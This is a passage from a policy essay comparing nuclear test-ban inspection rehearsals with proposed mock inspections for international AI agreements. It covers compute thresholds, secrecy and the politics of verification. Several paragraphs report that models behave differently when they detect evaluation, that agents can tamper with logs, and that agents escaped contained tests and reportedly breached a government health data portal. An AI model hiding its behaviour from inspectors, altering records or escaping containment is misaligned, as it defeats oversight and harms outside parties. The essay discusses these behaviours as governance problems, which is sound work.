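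Other projects rehearse different parts. Amodo is building a pilot system to re-run declared work. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes senior German, Dutch and French officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis, which is practice for governing in an emergency rather than for inspecting. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment*, the description of a conference session, proposes simulations that stress-test the wording of AI treaties and rules. The test-ban exercises already tested wording this way when the players in Kazakhstan argued over comments on the progress report, although the ITU description claims that no equivalent method exists.

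### Where the comparison is weakest

Test-ban inspectors know what they are looking for, because every nuclear explosion breaks the treaty. The size of an AI training run is a less reliable sign of danger, since a run of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations might be harmless and a smaller one might produce something dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect possible harm from AI in advance. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computing power to answer.

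An exercise can avoid this problem by using a narrow rule. The organisers could then test whether inspectors can enforce the rule, but not whether it makes anyone safer. The rule would also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a gap like the twelve years between the exercises in Jordan and Namibia would make the earlier results nearly useless.

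Secrets are another difficulty, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, unlike one who sees a hidden bunker. Even harmless-looking records can reveal a lot. Daley notes that chip outages could show how reliable a country's computers are, and that a rival could store such data and analyse it later with better AI. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. To help settle this, the control team in an exercise could plant invented secrets in the data centre, and a separate group could try to reconstruct them from everything the inspectors took away.

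Unlike a nuclear test site, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research in which leading models behaved differently under evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it notices inspectors, it could pass both the rehearsal and the real inspection. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers, such as power records and chip counts, would be harder for it to influence. But the investigators at OpenAI found that agents with access to the computers can tamper with logs.

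Finally, an AI test can cause real damage, because the live agent being tested may itself be dangerous, whereas a nuclear field exercise involves no bomb. In 2026, agents broke out of supposedly contained tests and got into the systems of outside organisations. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government broadcaster VOA, says that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

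Using isolated computers would make the exercise safer but less realistic. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the American government pay expert teams to try to corrupt AI systems at leading companies. For attacks on the training process, it advises using isolated computers and copies of the training system, because attacking a real run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. It acknowledges that such tests may not be realistic enough. A scenario about computing limits would lose little realism, since the control team could break the limit by training a model too weak to hurt anyone. Much more would be lost in a search for dangerous abilities, because good results with a weak model may not carry over to a strong one.

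### Readiness or an excuse?

The Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent for early practice. Daley describes how it spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the test-ban treaty's verification system. He wants AI specialists to start with national or unofficial exercises in much shorter cycles. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. If a crisis suddenly made governments willing to sign an agreement, they would be more likely to include inspections that somebody had already tried.

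The opposite risk is that practice could become a substitute for the right to inspect. A company that had hosted a friendly exercise could point to it when a parliament proposed compulsory inspections, and a government could announce more research instead of negotiating. This could easily happen now. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that Washington and Beijing planned to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI at the same summit, but that their emergency channel for AI incidents was not yet working.

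Failed exercises could also be misused. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year, Washington wanted seven, and they failed to agree on a complete test ban. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept and did not come from seismology. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every trick that fooled the inspectors in a rehearsal as proof that no agreement can work.

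The test-ban treaty's history doesn't really support the charge that rehearsals delay a mandate. The treaty had already gone almost twelve years without entering into force when the inspectors set out for Semipalatinsk. The exercises have not brought it into force since, so there is little reason to expect a mock AI inspection to produce an agreement. But if the organisers published a list of the inspectors' requests that the host refused, it could make the lack of an agreement harder to ignore and show legislators and negotiators which powers a real inspectorate would need.
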